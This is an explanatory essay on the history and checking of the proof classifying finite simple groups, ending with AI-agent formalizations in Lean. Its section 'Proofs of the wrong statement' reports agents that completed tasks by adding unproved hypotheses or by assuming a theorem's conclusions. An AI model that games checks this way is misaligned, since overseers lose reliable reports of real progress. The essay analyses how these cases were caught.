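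Movshovitz-Hadar connects the proclamation with Robert Griess's construction of the Monster, which she dates to 1981 and Solomon dates to 1980. The construction can't have completed the proof, because it showed that one group on the list exists, and the open question was whether the list had left any groups out.

Gorenstein's own books give a better idea of how much of the proof he had. He published a general introduction to the classification in 1982 and the first volume of a detailed outline in 1983. As its subtitle says, that volume covers the groups of noncharacteristic 2 type, so it leaves out the quasithin case. Gorenstein died in 1992 without publishing an outline of the other half, and Aschbacher, Lyons, Smith and Solomon published one in 2011. A reader of the 1983 volume could therefore learn that Gorenstein considered the classification complete, but would not find an account of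 the quasithin argument.

Mason stopped work on the quasithin case before he had finished, few people had copies of his manuscript, and the missing subcases came to light in 1989. Solomon described the problem in the Notices of the American Mathematical Society in February 1995, where any mathematician could read about it, fourteen years after the date Gorenstein gave for the completion of the classification. The same article presents the classification as a result that a vast literature of theorems "combines to yield", and mentions the state of the quasithin proof several pages later.

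It is much less clear what Gorenstein knew in 1981. Movshovitz-Hadar writes that Gorenstein had wrong information about crucial parts of the proof, but does not say who gave it to him. Most likely, he took Mason's announcement to mean that the argument was finished and only needed writing up, which is how specialists later described it to Serre. Or by "completed" he may have meant that someone was working on every case and nobody doubted the answers. Either would have led to the same sentence in 1983 without anyone hiding anything.

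### Why nobody caught it sooner

Mason never submitted his paper to a journal, so it never went through refereeing, the strongest formal check that mathematics had. The project's own records did not make up for this, because a case counted as finished once the person assigned to it announced a result. Apparently, nobody else had to confirm that a complete text existed.

The slow distribution probably also helped hide the missing subcases. If a manuscript arrives in sections over several years, a reader who doesn't find a subcase can reasonably expect it in the next section. And once people knew that Mason himself thought the approach outdated, few had much reason to work through 800 pages of it.

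Heavy use of the theorem did not reveal the gap in its proof either. Aschbacher wrote in 2004, in the passage that the University of St Andrews reproduces, that virtually none of the major problems in finite group theory that were open before 1980 remained open. But the list of groups was right all along, so every valid deduction from it gave a true result, and true results couldn't show that part of the proof was missing. Applications could have exposed an error in the list if they had happened to involve a missing group.

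The same confidence affected how people wrote and read the arguments. Ronan says that authors usually wrote papers like the quasithin manuscript in the spirit of closing things off, so they took a contradiction as proof that a configuration was impossible. But some of the contradictions came from mistakes. He quotes John Conway's 1980 account of setting out with David Wales to construct the Rudvalis group, one of the sporadic groups. They soon derived a contradiction, condensed it onto one side of a sheet of paper, and could not find the mistake after several days. They were so convinced that the group existed that they put the sheet aside and constructed the group by another route. Another group theorist told Conway that he had also disproved the group's existence, assuming only that it contained a certain subgroup, which it does contain.

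Conway worried that someone without such conviction might have "disproved" a real group somewhere in the classification. The Rudvalis group is quasithin. It was not part of Mason's case, because some of its involutions have a component in their centralizers, but it belongs to the wider case that Aschbacher and Smith later treated. A prover who expects a case to end in a known group can check each step against that group. When no group is expected, there is nothing to check against and everybody hopes for a contradiction, so a wrong step is unusually hard to spot. Before 2004, I would have given this reason for doubting the case the most weight, since it bears on whether the list of groups was right as well as on whether anyone had proved it.

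### Aschbacher and Smith's new proof

Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith started again in January 1996 rather than try to finish Mason's manuscript. According to the abstract of *Quasithin Groups* (1998), they aimed for a "new and more general classification". Their proof does not depend on Mason's arguments.

They classified the simple groups G that satisfy three conditions:

- G is quasithin, so e(G) is at most 2.
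- G has even characteristic. This means that in every 2-local subgroup M that contains one of the largest 2-subgroups of G, anything that commutes with all of M's largest normal 2-subgroup already lies inside that normal subgroup.
- Every simple group that occurs as a section of a proper subgroup of G (a quotient of one of its subgroups) is on the classification's list.

The last condition is that G is a smallest missing group. This lets the authors use everything known about the simple pieces of P₁ and P₂ without citing the classification itself, so the argument is not circular. It also makes their theorem one part of the larger proof. A conclusion about all quasithin groups, without this condition, also depends on the other cases.

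They proved more than Mason had attempted, because they assumed a weaker condition on characteristic. Characteristic 2 type requires the same property of every 2-local subgroup, while even characteristic requires it only of those that contain a largest 2-subgroup. The Mathieu group M₁₂, which has 95,040 = 2⁶ × 3³ × 5 × 11 members, has even characteristic but is not of characteristic 2 type. Some of its involutions have a centralizer with 240 members and A₅ as a component, which rules out characteristic 2 type. The highest power of 2 that divides 240 is 2⁴, so that centralizer cannot contain a 2-subgroup with 2⁶ members, and even characteristic requires nothing of it.

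This extra generality made the proof longer, but it meant the theorem could be used in both the original classification proof and the second-generation proof, which divide their cases slightly differently.

The answer is a list of groups that were already known. Most are groups of Lie type in characteristic 2 with a one-part or two-part geometry. The exceptions include GL(4, 2), GL(5, 2), a few alternating groups, a few groups of Lie type in odd characteristic, and eleven sporadic groups, among them M₁₂, the largest Mathieu group M₂₄, Janko's fourth group and the Rudvalis group. The number of isolated groups on the list helps explain why no uniform argument was available.

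Aschbacher and Smith divided the work into two volumes. The first works out the structure of the groups that can occur as 2-local subgroups of a quasithin group, which they call strongly quasithin groups. It also collects general results whose proofs were scattered through the literature. The second volume proves the main theorem, then extends it to the slightly different class of groups that the second-generation proof needs. This arrangement helps a checker, who can look up a background fact used in the second volume and find its precise statement and justification in the first.

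The two volumes total 1,221 pages, against about 800 for Mason's typescript. Part of the difference comes from the new theorem covering more groups and the volumes including a great deal of background, so the page counts don't show how much Mason had left out.

### Who checked 1,221 pages?

At five pages every working day, one reader would need about a year to check both volumes, if that pace is realistic for such a dense argument. Specialists had time to start checking before publication. Solomon's 2001 history already listed the work as "to appear" and predicted that it would come out in 2001 or 2002. Solomon (2018), in *Afterword to the Article “A Brief History of the Classification of the Finite Simple Groups”*, recalls that the number theorist Serge Lang telephoned to scold him for this, arguing that nobody can say a theorem will be proved until it is. In 2003 Serre was still asking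 for other experts to check the manuscript. The volumes appeared in November 2004.

People had time to read the proof, but they may not have done so. When the volumes came out, there was no second proof of the quasithin theorem to compare them with, since Mason's was incomplete and the amalgam proof did not exist. Confidence rested on the two authors' very strong record, on whoever had read the manuscript for them or for the publisher, and on the answer's agreement with the list everyone expected. Conway's story is a reason to be careful about relying on that agreement. Still, the situation was much better than in 1983, because anyone could now get the complete argument, and critics could point to the page and step they thought was wrong.

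Aschbacher claimed less than many people claimed for him. In August 2004, a few months before the volumes came out, he reviewed the state of the whole proof in *The Status of the Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*. Plus Magazine quotes his conclusion that, as far as he knew, no gaps were left, so mathematicians could treat the classification as a theorem "for the moment". He allowed that somebody might find another gap, and four years later two group theorists published a repair of one.

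### The missing cover of M₂₂

This gap was in the other half of the proof, which deals with the groups of odd type. That half requires finding, for every known component K, each simple group G in which K almost fills the centralizer of an involution. Group theorists call such a K a standard component.

The list of possible K is longer than the list of simple groups, because a component may have central members besides the identity, which commute with every member of the component. Such a component is called a cover of the simple group that remains when the central members are ignored. For example, A₅ has a cover with 120 members, the 2 × 2 matrices of determinant 1 with entries modulo 5. The number of covers a simple group has depends on its Schur multiplier, an abelian group that has to be calculated separately for each simple group.

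That calculation went wrong twice for M₂₂, a Mathieu group with 443,520 members. N. Burgoyne and Paul Fong published 3 as the size of the multiplier in 1966 and corrected it to 6 in 1968. In 1979 Pierre Mazet showed that the size is 12. The multiplier is cyclic, so M₂₂ has one cover for each divisor of 12 greater than 1, with 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12 central members. Someone who still used the value 6 would miss the covers with 4 and 12.

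Koichiro Harada and Solomon published the repair in 2008. Nie, Zhang and colleagues, who have formalized several early parts of the classification, describe the gap in *FORMATHEORIA* (2026) as an omitted case in which the standard component is a cover of M₂₂. Wikipedia's article on the classification attributes the omission to the wrong value of the multiplier.

The repair fitted into a single journal paper and added no new group to the list, so it was much smaller than the quasithin case. But it is at least as interesting as evidence about the checking. The quasithin gap was an open secret among specialists by the 1990s, and much of the worry about the classification concentrated on it. The M₂₂ case was in a part of the proof that people considered settled. It was still open when Aschbacher wrote in August 2004, so strictly speaking the original proof was incomplete even after he and Smith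 had finished the quasithin case.

### What a reviewer could have seen

A reviewer could have found either gap without following the group theory in detail. Listing the work that settles each case, and where it appeared, is enough to reveal the quasithin gap. The table does this for some of the cases as of the end of 1983, using entries from the bibliography of Solomon's 2001 history.

| Case | Work that treats it | In print by the end of 1983? |
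|---|---|---|
| Odd order | Feit and Thompson | Yes, 1963 |
| 2-rank 2 | Alperin, Brauer and Gorenstein, among others | Yes, 1970 and 1973 |
| Characteristic 2 type, e(G) at most 1 | Aschbacher | Yes, 1978 |
| Characteristic 2 type, e(G) = 2 | Mason | No, unpublished typescript |
| Characteristic 2 type, e(G) at least 3 | Gorenstein and Lyons; Gilman and Griess; others | Yes, 1983 |

When such a table lists an unpublished manuscript, the reviewer can ask its author whether a complete text exists and whether the author considers it finished. Mason had abandoned his paper, so an honest answer to the second question would have been no. An unpublished manuscript doesn't prove there is a gap, since a careful argument can go unpublished for years. The same bibliography lists two other unpublished typescripts, one by Gorenstein and Lyons and one by Stellmacher.

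This table would not have exposed the M₂₂ gap, since the papers on standard components were in print. To find that gap, the reviewer needs a finer list, with a row for every possible component, including every cover, and has to read the hypotheses of the cited theorems closely to see which rows they fill. The list also has to be updated whenever a fact behind it changes. Mazet's correction, which appeared in 1979, two years before the date Gorenstein gave for the proof's completion, added two covers of M₂₂ to the list. Somebody should have asked then which theorem dealt with them.

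## Rewriting the proof as a second check

Gorenstein, Lyons and Solomon began the second-generation proof in 1982 because the original was hard to consult and to trust. Solomon recalls that some of its articles cited unpublished articles. Remmert and Waldecker, in EMS Magazine (2026), quote the first volume of the new series, which calls the old proof's organization "rather inefficient" and mentions "some duplications and false starts".

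Someone who carefully copies out an argument will notice unclear steps and missing references, but can easily repeat a subtle mistake. A different argument for the same conclusion is a better test, because a false conclusion would require a separate mistake in each argument. The new series repeats some of the original arguments and replaces others, and in a few places it cites the same text as the original proof.

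### What the books may assume

The series is meant to prove everything except a short, clearly specified list of background results. A theorem that isn't on the list needs a new proof in the books, even if a good journal published it decades ago. The series therefore separates background references, which the proof may rely on, from expository references, which only help the reader. Roger Carter wrote two books on groups of Lie type, and only the 1972 one is a background reference. The first printing of Number 1 got these two references wrong, a slip that misinforms anyone checking what the proof relies on.

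A violation in Number 7 took more work to fix. One of the lemmas there was a theorem of MacWilliams about groups whose number of members is a power of 2. Nobody doubted the theorem, but it wasn't on the list and the series doesn't prove it. Capdeboscq and colleagues replaced the lemma with a weaker one from Number 6. The new lemma was too weak for a later argument, so they rewrote most of a section, and the rewrite takes up about five pages of their errata.

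The list can also grow. By 2018 the authors had added Phan theory, a body of recent theorems that they use to identify many groups of Lie type. Anyone checking the finished series will have to check the proofs of those theorems too. The rewriting also still doesn't cover the proof of the odd order theorem.

### What was still missing in 2025

The authors first hoped to fit the proof into 3,000 or 4,000 pages. *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015) reports that by 2015 Solomon expected ten volumes and 6,000 to 7,000 pages. In 2018 the forecast was twelve volumes by 2023. *Additional Material for the Book*, by Lyons and Solomon, lists ten. Six appeared between 1994 and 2004 and, after a fourteen-year gap, four more between 2018 and 2023.

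The first eight volumes complete the groups of odd type and most of the generic even case. In 2018 Solomon listed three remaining problems:

- The bicharacteristic case. Some groups of even type with e(G) at least 4 also behave as if they belonged to characteristic 3. Many sporadic groups do this. Solomon expected Number 9, which came out in 2021, to deal with them.
- The uniqueness case. The generic argument sometimes produces a proper subgroup that contains all, or almost all, of the p-local subgroups around one largest p-subgroup, for an odd prime p. The authors have to show that this cannot happen. They had a 600-page manuscript by Gernot Stroth and substantial drafts by Richard Foote, Gorenstein and Lyons, but none of the ten volumes is the one planned for this case.
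- The case e(G) = 3, just beyond the quasithin groups.

The last of these became a separate problem because the series relies on Aschbacher and Smith's volumes for the quasithin case, and those volumes cover less than the small even case as Number 1 had defined it. Number 1 included groups with e(G) = 3 as long as 3 was the only prime that reached that rank. Aschbacher and Smith kept to e(G) at most 2, which Solomon finds understandable given the size of the job. The leftover groups went back to the main series, and in 2018 Solomon thought that finishing by 2023 depended mostly on them. The authors noticed this gap between two parts of the proof and reported it in print.

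Lyons and Solomon explain in *A reduction theorem for simple groups with e(G) = 3* (2025) that Number 10 settled part of the case, for groups that have more than three independent commuting elements of the relevant prime order outside the 2-local subgroups. They work on one obstruction in the remaining part, for primes larger than 3, and say the resulting theorem will appear in "a forthcoming volume". So in 2025, 43 years after the rewriting began, the second proof was still incomplete.

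### How different the new argument is

The original proof used elements of odd prime order to study generic groups of characteristic 2 type. The second-generation proof extends this into a general method for large groups of both odd and even type. The method is to find a prime p, which may be 2, such that the centralizer of some element of order p has a suitable component.

GL(6, 4), the group of invertible 6 × 6 matrices with entries from a system of four elements, is an example. That system contains an element ω ≠ 1 with ω³ = 1, and the diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1, ω, ω, ω², ω² has order 3. The matrices in the group that commute with it are those made up of three 2 × 2 blocks along the diagonal, so its centralizer has three components. Each is a copy of SL(2, 4), which is isomorphic to A₅. The centralizers of involutions in GL(6, 4) have no components, so we learn much more about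 this group from an element of order 3.

The new proof also replaces characteristic 2 type with a broader condition called even type. The cases of the two proofs therefore do not match one for one, so a case missed in one proof has a fair chance of turning up in the other.

Stroth's *The uniqueness case* (2009) proves its result by a different route from Aschbacher's original proof, using the amalgam method and assuming less. Lyons and Solomon's work on e(G) = 3 is closer to the original. They aim for the same division into cases as Aschbacher and replace much of his signalizer analysis with more elementary arguments, but they still need the signalizer method in one subcase, and Aschbacher helped them with it. For involutions, Number 4 contains the uniqueness work of Bender and Aschbacher. The quasithin case, which has the worst history, has no second proof, because both versions of the classification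 cite the same two volumes.

Both versions also start from a smallest missing group and use facts about known groups to analyse its subgroups. If one of these facts is wrong, as the Schur multiplier of M₂₂ was, the mistake can affect both proofs.

### Two other programmes

Ulrich Meierfrankenfeld, Bernd Stellmacher and Gernot Stroth lead a programme that takes the opposite approach to the even groups. In a matrix group over a system of 2ⁿ elements, they study subgroups like P₁ and P₂ in GL(3, 2), which are built around 2-subgroups, rather than the centralizers of elements of odd order.

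Their main tool is a "large" subgroup. For a prime p, a p-subgroup Q of G is large if it satisfies two conditions:

C_G(Q) ≤ Q, and N_G(U) ≤ N_G(Q) for every subgroup U ≠ 1 of Z(Q).

Here C_G(Q) is the set of elements of G that commute with all of Q, and Z(Q) is the set of those that lie in Q. So nothing outside Q commutes with all of Q, and any element that normalizes a nontrivial subgroup of Z(Q) also normalizes Q. Meierfrankenfeld, Stellmacher and Stroth proved in a 2016 memoir that this is enough to work out most of the maximal p-local subgroups.

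Aschbacher leads a third programme, which works with 2-fusion systems instead of groups. If S is a largest 2-subgroup of a finite group G, the 2-fusion system of G consists of all the ways in which conjugation by elements of G carries one subgroup of S onto another. One can also define such systems by axioms, without starting from a group, and try to classify the simple ones. Aschbacher has concentrated on those of odd type.

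A missing simple group of odd type might then show up as an unfamiliar fusion system. But different groups can have the same system, as the simple groups G₂(3) and G₂(5) do, so a missing group could go unnoticed because its system matches that of a known group. There is also a known family of simple systems, the Benson–Solomon systems, that comes from no finite group.

Solomon wrote in 2018 that if all three programmes succeed, there will be two substantially different treatments of most of the classification, but only one of the odd order theorem. That is some way off, as Henke and Salati (2026) still write in *Large subgroups of fusion systems and localities* of the Meierfrankenfeld–Stellmacher–Stroth programme being complete "one day".

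Henke and Salati also found a gap in a paper by Meierfrankenfeld and Stroth while translating it into the language of fusion systems, and they outline a repair. They had chosen the paper mainly because it was fairly short, so they weren't looking for a weak one. One paper is far too small a sample to estimate an error rate, but it does suggest that translating a proof into another setting makes people read it more closely than refereeing does.

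### What the errata contain

The second-generation authors publish a list of known errors. The March 2022 version has about 120 entries for the first nine volumes, most of them slips. The table gives examples of the four kinds of defect.

| Kind | Place | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Number 3, p. 261 | One Fischer group, Fi₂₄′, printed in place of another, Fi₂₃ |
| Missing hypothesis | Number 2, p. 172 | A lemma needs a map that respects a certain ordering |
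| Missing hypothesis | Number 9, p. 312 | A statement has to exclude q = 2 and q = 8 |
| False statement | Number 3, p. 332 | A theorem misdescribes certain subgroups of the Ree groups, a family of Lie type |
| Missing case | Number 3, p. 354 | A proof treats subgroups of rank 2 and omits the step that reduces higher ranks to them |
| Missing case | Number 3, p. 383 | A list of possible groups leaves out PSL(2, 8) and a Suzuki group |

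The false statement is a mild example, because a corrected description could replace it. A lemma in Number 7 may have been worse. Capdeboscq and colleagues replaced it with two new lemmas and rewrote the end of a proof elsewhere in the volume. They don't say whether the old lemma was false or only badly proved.

All of these repairs are local, and none adds a group to the classification. Still, the omission of PSL(2, 8) is uncomfortable, because the group has only 504 elements and every expert knows it, yet it was missing from a list in a book that was meant to be careful.

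About two thirds of the entries concern Number 3, which collects properties of the known simple groups. It is full of tables and formulas, where slips are easy to make, and people working on other problems are most likely to consult this volume. The list has no entries for Number 4, which could mean that the volume is very accurate or that few people have read it closely, since the number of errors found depends partly on how many people read a volume.

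The authors thank eighteen people by name, and the word "including" suggests there were others. The eighteen include Thompson and Alperin, who worked on the original proof, and Stroth, who is writing part of the new one. Because the authors thank everyone together, we can't tell who found the serious errors, or whether they found them by checking a proof or by trying to use a result.

### The ATLAS and the subgroup it ruled out

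Most group theorists look up facts about individual simple groups in the *ATLAS of Finite Groups*, which John Conway and four colleagues published in 1985. It is one of the most used references in the field, so its corrections give a good idea of what errors readers can find by using a text.

Some tables in the ATLAS have built-in checks. A character table, for example, gives the dimensions of a group's basic representations by matrices, and the squares of these dimensions must add up to the size of the group. For A₅ the dimensions are 1, 3, 3, 4 and 5, and their squares add up to 60. Lists of subgroups have no check this simple. *Corrections to the ATLAS of Finite Groups* (Wilson, Parker and Bray, 1999) gives sixteen corrections beyond those published in 1995, and more than half of them concern subgroups. In several, the ATLAS had the right pieces but put them together wrongly. Two others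 add the same missing condition to the definitions of two Suzuki groups.

Some entries had no published proof to check. For example, Wilson (2018), in *Maximal subgroups of ²E₆(2) and its automorphism groups*, gave a computer-assisted proof of a known list of subgroups and noted that the literature contained no earlier proof.

The most worrying correction concerns L₂(41), also called PSL(2, 41), a group with 34,440 members that the ATLAS listed as not being a subgroup of the Monster. *Addenda and Corrigenda*, a list of updates to the 2003 edition, reports that the proof was invalid and that the Monster does have such a subgroup, unique up to conjugation. The mistake doesn't affect the list of simple groups, since both groups are on it. But much of the classification consists of proofs that something cannot exist, and this proof of that kind reached a false conclusion about one of the most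 closely studied groups in mathematics.

*Addenda and Corrigenda* has 44 entries, and only four are marked as mathematical errors. The worst error, which concerns L₂(41), isn't among those four because it is filed as new information, so counting the marks doesn't show how serious the errors were.

### Fifty years without a new sporadic group

Mathematicians discovered 21 sporadic groups between 1965 and 1975 and have found none since. They have also used the classification constantly without running into a contradiction. Both facts are evidence for the theorem that doesn't depend on anybody having read the proof.

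The classification's use in other proofs supports it only to the extent that a missing group would have been noticed. Many of these proofs work by checking each group on the list. Mathematicians used this method to show that two elements can generate any finite simple group. If a missing group needed three, the result would be false, but checking the list wouldn't reveal the error.

Other applications could more easily expose a missing group. Suppose a finite group permutes at least two objects and can move any of them to any other. The classification implies that some member of the group whose order is a power of a prime moves every object. Solomon points out that this is equivalent to a statement in number theory, that certain invariants of number fields called relative Brauer groups are always infinite. So a missing group would produce a counterexample in number theory if and only if it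 broke the rule about permutations, and somebody could find that counterexample without knowing any of the classification.

The lack of discoveries since 1975 is harder to interpret, because people had less reason to search once they believed the list was complete. A large group could also be especially hard to find by accident. I still count the fifty years as good evidence against a missing group that is small or appears naturally in geometry or combinatorics, but as much weaker evidence against a huge and isolated one.

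An expert's case analysis has missed a real simple group before. Thompson spent years classifying the simple groups whose local subgroups are all solvable, meaning that the simple pieces of those subgroups are all cyclic. In the last paper of the series, *Nonsolvable finite groups all of whose local subgroups are solvable, VI* (1974), Thompson admitted that his earlier work on one case was faulty and had missed the Tits group. He filled the gap and added the group to his theorem. Anyone could check his theorem against the known groups, but that check would not reveal the omission of a group nobody had discovered.

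### The experts are getting old

Davies wrote that nobody had ever put the whole proof on paper, and that no single person would be able to understand it. This prompted Aschbacher, Lyons, Smith and Solomon to write their 2011 overview, a 347-page book that mainly outlines the even case (AMS, 2011). The overview shows a newcomer which papers prove what and how they fit together, but the newcomer still has to read those papers to check the steps.

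By 2015 the four authors were between 66 and 71, and they may have been the only people alive who understood the whole proof. Smith said they wanted to get the ideas down while they still could. Solomon did not know of anyone who had read all the proof. He and Lyons had recruited a few younger mathematicians, including Inna Capdeboscq, who became a co-author of the later volumes. But recruiting was difficult because many young mathematicians considered the classification finished and wanted to work on something new.

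Some of the second-generation project's authors and readers have died too. Gorenstein died before its first volume came out. Of the eighteen people the authors thank for finding errors, at least four have died: Chat-Yin Ho, James Humphreys, Gary Seitz and Jon Alperin. When Lyons and Solomon reached the difficult subcase of e(G) = 3, they could still ask Aschbacher, who had proved the original theorem more than forty years earlier.

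## How the classification was put through a proof checker

*Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) presented a formal statement of the classification in Lean seven years before Lean users had a proof of it. In place of a proof, it used "omitted", an axiom that lets the user skip any proof.

Little more had been formalized five years later, when Wu (2024) asked other Lean users about progress in *The state of finite simple groups*. Apart from the 2019 work, Wu and the people who replied could point only to a proof that the alternating groups are simple, definitions of some groups of Lie type, and a few student theses. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that the proof of the classification was so long that people had no hope of formalizing it. He thought it should become a standard challenge for AI, because its arguments need much less machinery than Fermat's Last Theorem does.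 AI agents formalized the proof within two years.

### Three projects

The odd order theorem was the first large part of the classification to pass a proof checker. Georges Gonthier and collaborators announced this in September 2012, after six years of work in Coq, a proof assistant renamed Rocq in 2025. Nie and colleagues later formalized the same theorem in Lean and compare the two versions in detail. Gonthier's team worked from later books by Bender and Glauberman and by Peterfalvi, rather than from Feit and Thompson's 255 pages, and wrote one file for almost every section. The theorem itself takes about 40,000 of the roughly 150,000 lines of code, which include the libraries. Most of the code is groundwork, such as basic finite group theory, that mathematicians take for granted in a research paper.

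Nie and colleagues gave the same two books, and one volume of the second-generation series, to FormaTheoria, a system of AI agents. Each agent is a language model that can read files, edit code and run Lean, and keeps working on a task until it succeeds or gives up. In about seven months, FormaTheoria proved the Bender–Suzuki theorem, which determines the simple groups with a strongly embedded subgroup. On the way it proved the odd order theorem and two theorems that rule out simple groups with certain patterns of involutions.

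Axiom then formalized the whole classification.

| | Odd order in Rocq | FormaTheoria | Axiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | 2012 | August 2026 | October 2026 |
| Main result | Odd order theorem | Bender–Suzuki theorem | Whole classification |
| Starting material | Two books | Three books | A plan with 108 milestones, 139 papers and books, earlier Lean libraries |
| Who wrote the proofs | People | AI agents, with people settling what the agents could not | Dozens of AI agents, directed by mathematicians and engineers |
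| Time | Six years | About seven months | 24 days |
| Code | About 150,000 lines with libraries | More than 994,000 lines | About 43.1 million lines |

The 24 days don't include a lot of earlier work that Axiom relied on. Axiom used Mathlib, the large general library that Lean users have been writing since 2017, and Tau Ceti, a newer library for which AI systems write and review the code while people write the plans and the review rules. According to *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, Axiom also took about 1.2 million lines from FormaTheoria's repository. Those lines make up less than 3% of the final code, but FormaTheoria had covered the first case in the tree and some of the tools that later cases rely on.

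The line counts also need careful interpretation. FormaTheoria's proof of the odd order theorem has 626,021 lines, about fifteen times as many as the Rocq proof's 40,549. Nie and colleagues point out that the two languages and their libraries differ, and that agents may introduce many small helper lemmas that a person would merge. On the 226 book pages that both projects cover section by section, the Rocq version has about 170 lines a page and the Lean version about 2,500. Dividing Axiom's 43.1 million lines by the rough total of 15,000 pages gives just under 3,000 a page. This suggests that Axiom's line count is about what to expect from AI-written Lean for a proof of this length.

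FormaTheoria did not copy the Rocq proof, and the two differ in one place. Gonthier's team followed Bender and Glauberman's appendix and used a subgroup that Lluis Puig had introduced, while FormaTheoria proved an older theorem of Glauberman that serves the same purpose. This difference makes the second formalization a slightly better check on the first than a translation would have been, although both depend on the same two books for the rest of the argument.

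### One result, from the page to Lean

Every task in FormaTheoria starts with a reference to a definition or theorem, such as a book title and theorem number.

1. One agent finds the pages and another transcribes them. The page images stay available in case the transcription is unclear.
2. A translator agent writes the statement in Lean and puts the placeholder "sorry" where the proof will go. If the statement needs a notion that nobody has formalized yet, the system stops, runs the whole procedure on that notion, and then starts the translation again.
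3. A reviewer agent compares the Lean statement with the source. It does not see the translator's reasoning or any earlier review. If it rejects the statement, it explains why, and the translator tries again.
4. A prover agent replaces the placeholder with a proof. If this is too hard, another agent proposes simpler helper lemmas. The system keeps a graph of the lemmas that are proved, still open or abandoned, so that the prover doesn't keep going down the same dead end. A missing prerequisite interrupts this step too.
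5. Lean checks the whole project. The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms, and no existing statement may have changed. To enforce this, the system records a fingerprint of every statement before the prover starts and compares the fingerprints afterwards.
6. If the new result doesn't fit together with an earlier one, a reconciler agent compares both with their sources and looks for a small repair that the sources support. All other agents pause while it works, because it may change statements that they are using.

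When the agents cannot settle something from the sources, they pass it to a person.

In the first part of Peterfalvi's book, the reviewer sent back the translations of 11 of the 14 sections at least once, and one section needed four rounds. An accepted translation may still be wrong, and a later section of this report looks at how well such reviews work.

The definition of a "type I" subgroup shows why two sources may need reconciling. The odd order proof sorts the largest proper subgroups of a smallest counterexample into five types. Each such subgroup M contains a certain normal subgroup H. A complement of H is a subgroup that shares only the identity with H and together with H produces all of M. For type I, Bender and Glauberman require every complement to meet a certain condition, while Peterfalvi requires only that at least one does. A group theorist would probably not notice the difference,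 because the Schur–Zassenhaus theorem shows that all the complements are conjugate, so if one meets the condition they all do. In Lean, however, somebody has to prove that the two definitions agree before they can be used interchangeably. FormaTheoria's prover wrote a lemma that connects them. The Rocq team had avoided the problem by choosing Peterfalvi's version and restating Bender and Glauberman's results to match.

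One worry in the human project was that errors hide where one paper relies on another, and the reconciler's changes bear on this. Nie and colleagues counted the declarations (named definitions and theorems) that it had to change. In the groups of sources where it made changes, it changed 284 of 10,417 declarations, and 192 of the 284 were in two sections of Peterfalvi's book. Those two sections use more results from other sections than any of the rest. Across the 14 sections of the book's first part, the share of declarations changed correlated at 0.86 with the number of such outside dependencies and at 0.61 with the number of declarations in the section. One mismatch can force changes to many declarations, so these figures don't count mistakes. They still suggest that a reviewer with limited time should start with the parts that rely most on other parts.

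### How the job grew

Nobody knew at the start how much mathematics FormaTheoria would have to formalize. People supplied three books, which accounted for 357 of the pages it used. The agents added twelve more sources and another 680 pages by following citations and missing prerequisites, so almost two thirds of the material came from outside the original plan. Axiom's project may have grown in a similar way. The map by Cureton and colleagues shows the 139 sources in the plan they gave their agents, and the finished project had 715. Those two totals may not count the same things, but in both projects the list of sources grew about fivefold.

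Page counts were a poor guide to the work involved. Section 1 of Bender and Glauberman's book and Section 9 of Peterfalvi's are both eight pages long, but the first became about 4,000 lines of Lean and the second about 73,000. Nie and colleagues attribute such differences partly to style. Peterfalvi often fixes a group and several functions at the start of a section, then uses them for many pages without restating their properties. For one result, the translator left out properties that Peterfalvi had set up nine pages earlier, and the prover got stuck until the reconciler found them.

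The dependency graph also shows that the proof is uneven. FormaTheoria's proof of the Bender–Suzuki theorem uses 30,298 of the project's declarations. Half of them have at most two layers of other project declarations beneath them, so agents could do most of the work in parallel. But the longest chain down from the final theorem has 458 steps, and between depths 342 and 360 there is exactly one declaration at each depth. These declarations come from a few pages of Peterfalvi's book, and adding agents probably could not have sped up work on them much.

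A smaller experiment measured how much parallel work helps. With all the statements already translated, proving Glauberman's Z* theorem, one of FormaTheoria's theorems, took 51.4 hours with one prover working at a time and 12.3 hours with up to ten working at once. The parallel run was about four times as fast but used 46% more tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

Lean also rules out the circular reasoning that Solomon had to watch for. A Lean proof can use only results that come earlier in the development, so a proof of part of the classification could not use a fact whose only proof relies on the classification.

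### Axiom's 24 days

Axiom opened a chat channel for the project on October 1, 2026. Its mathematicians and engineers used the literature and existing Lean libraries to draw up a plan with 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. Cureton and colleagues credit 31 people, eight of them with mathematical contributions.

The first agents began claiming tasks on October 2 from a shared list on GitHub, where the code is hosted. 机器之心 reports that some agents split theorems into parts, some searched for existing results, some wrote proofs, and others reviewed statements or merged code. An agent that needed a result nobody had proved yet could hand it to another agent as a new task. 虎嗅's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), another Chinese press account, adds that lead agents broke up the hardest arguments and that all the results went into one shared codebase. Mathematicians dealt with the main obstacles.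 Axiom's system, AxiomProver, coordinated the work with a changing mix of language models, which the company has not named.

By October 10 the agents had proved that the Monster exists and is simple. The existence proof used the 196,884-dimensional algebra from which Griess had constructed the group in 1980. Less than two years earlier, Wu had called the Monster the biggest obstacle among the sporadic groups.

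### Proofs of the wrong statement

Early in the project, Axiom's agents repeatedly finished tasks by adding hypotheses that nobody had proved. If the task was to show that every simple group with property A is on the list, an agent might show this only for groups that also have property B, or only on the assumption that some other hard theorem is true. Lean accepts such a proof because it correctly proves the statement the agent wrote, even though the project needs a different statement.

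Axiom deleted tens of thousands of lines that depended on such assumptions and reorganized the work. The deleted lines equal well under 1% of the final code's length, but the mistake could have wasted much more work if agents had kept building on those results.

FormaTheoria made a more extreme version of the same mistake with theorem (12.6) in Peterfalvi's book. The translator put the theorem's conclusions among its assumptions, which made the proof trivial, and Lean accepted it. The mistake was discovered when the prover tried to use (12.6) to prove a later result, (12.16), and found that it would first have to prove the conclusions it wanted to get from (12.6). The reconciler then compared the statement with its use in (12.16) and corrected it. The fingerprints could not have caught this mistake because they stop a prover from adding a hypothesis to an existing statement, and this statement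 was already wrong when the prover started.

Both examples show why a count of finished tasks is poor evidence while a formalization is under way, but they are less worrying once it is complete. An added hypothesis stays in the theorem's statement, and anyone who uses the theorem has to prove the hypothesis first. So if the main theorem has no extra hypotheses and its proof uses no extra axioms, the proof must also establish every added hypothesis it relies on. A person still has to read the main theorem's statement and the definitions behind it, which a later section discusses.

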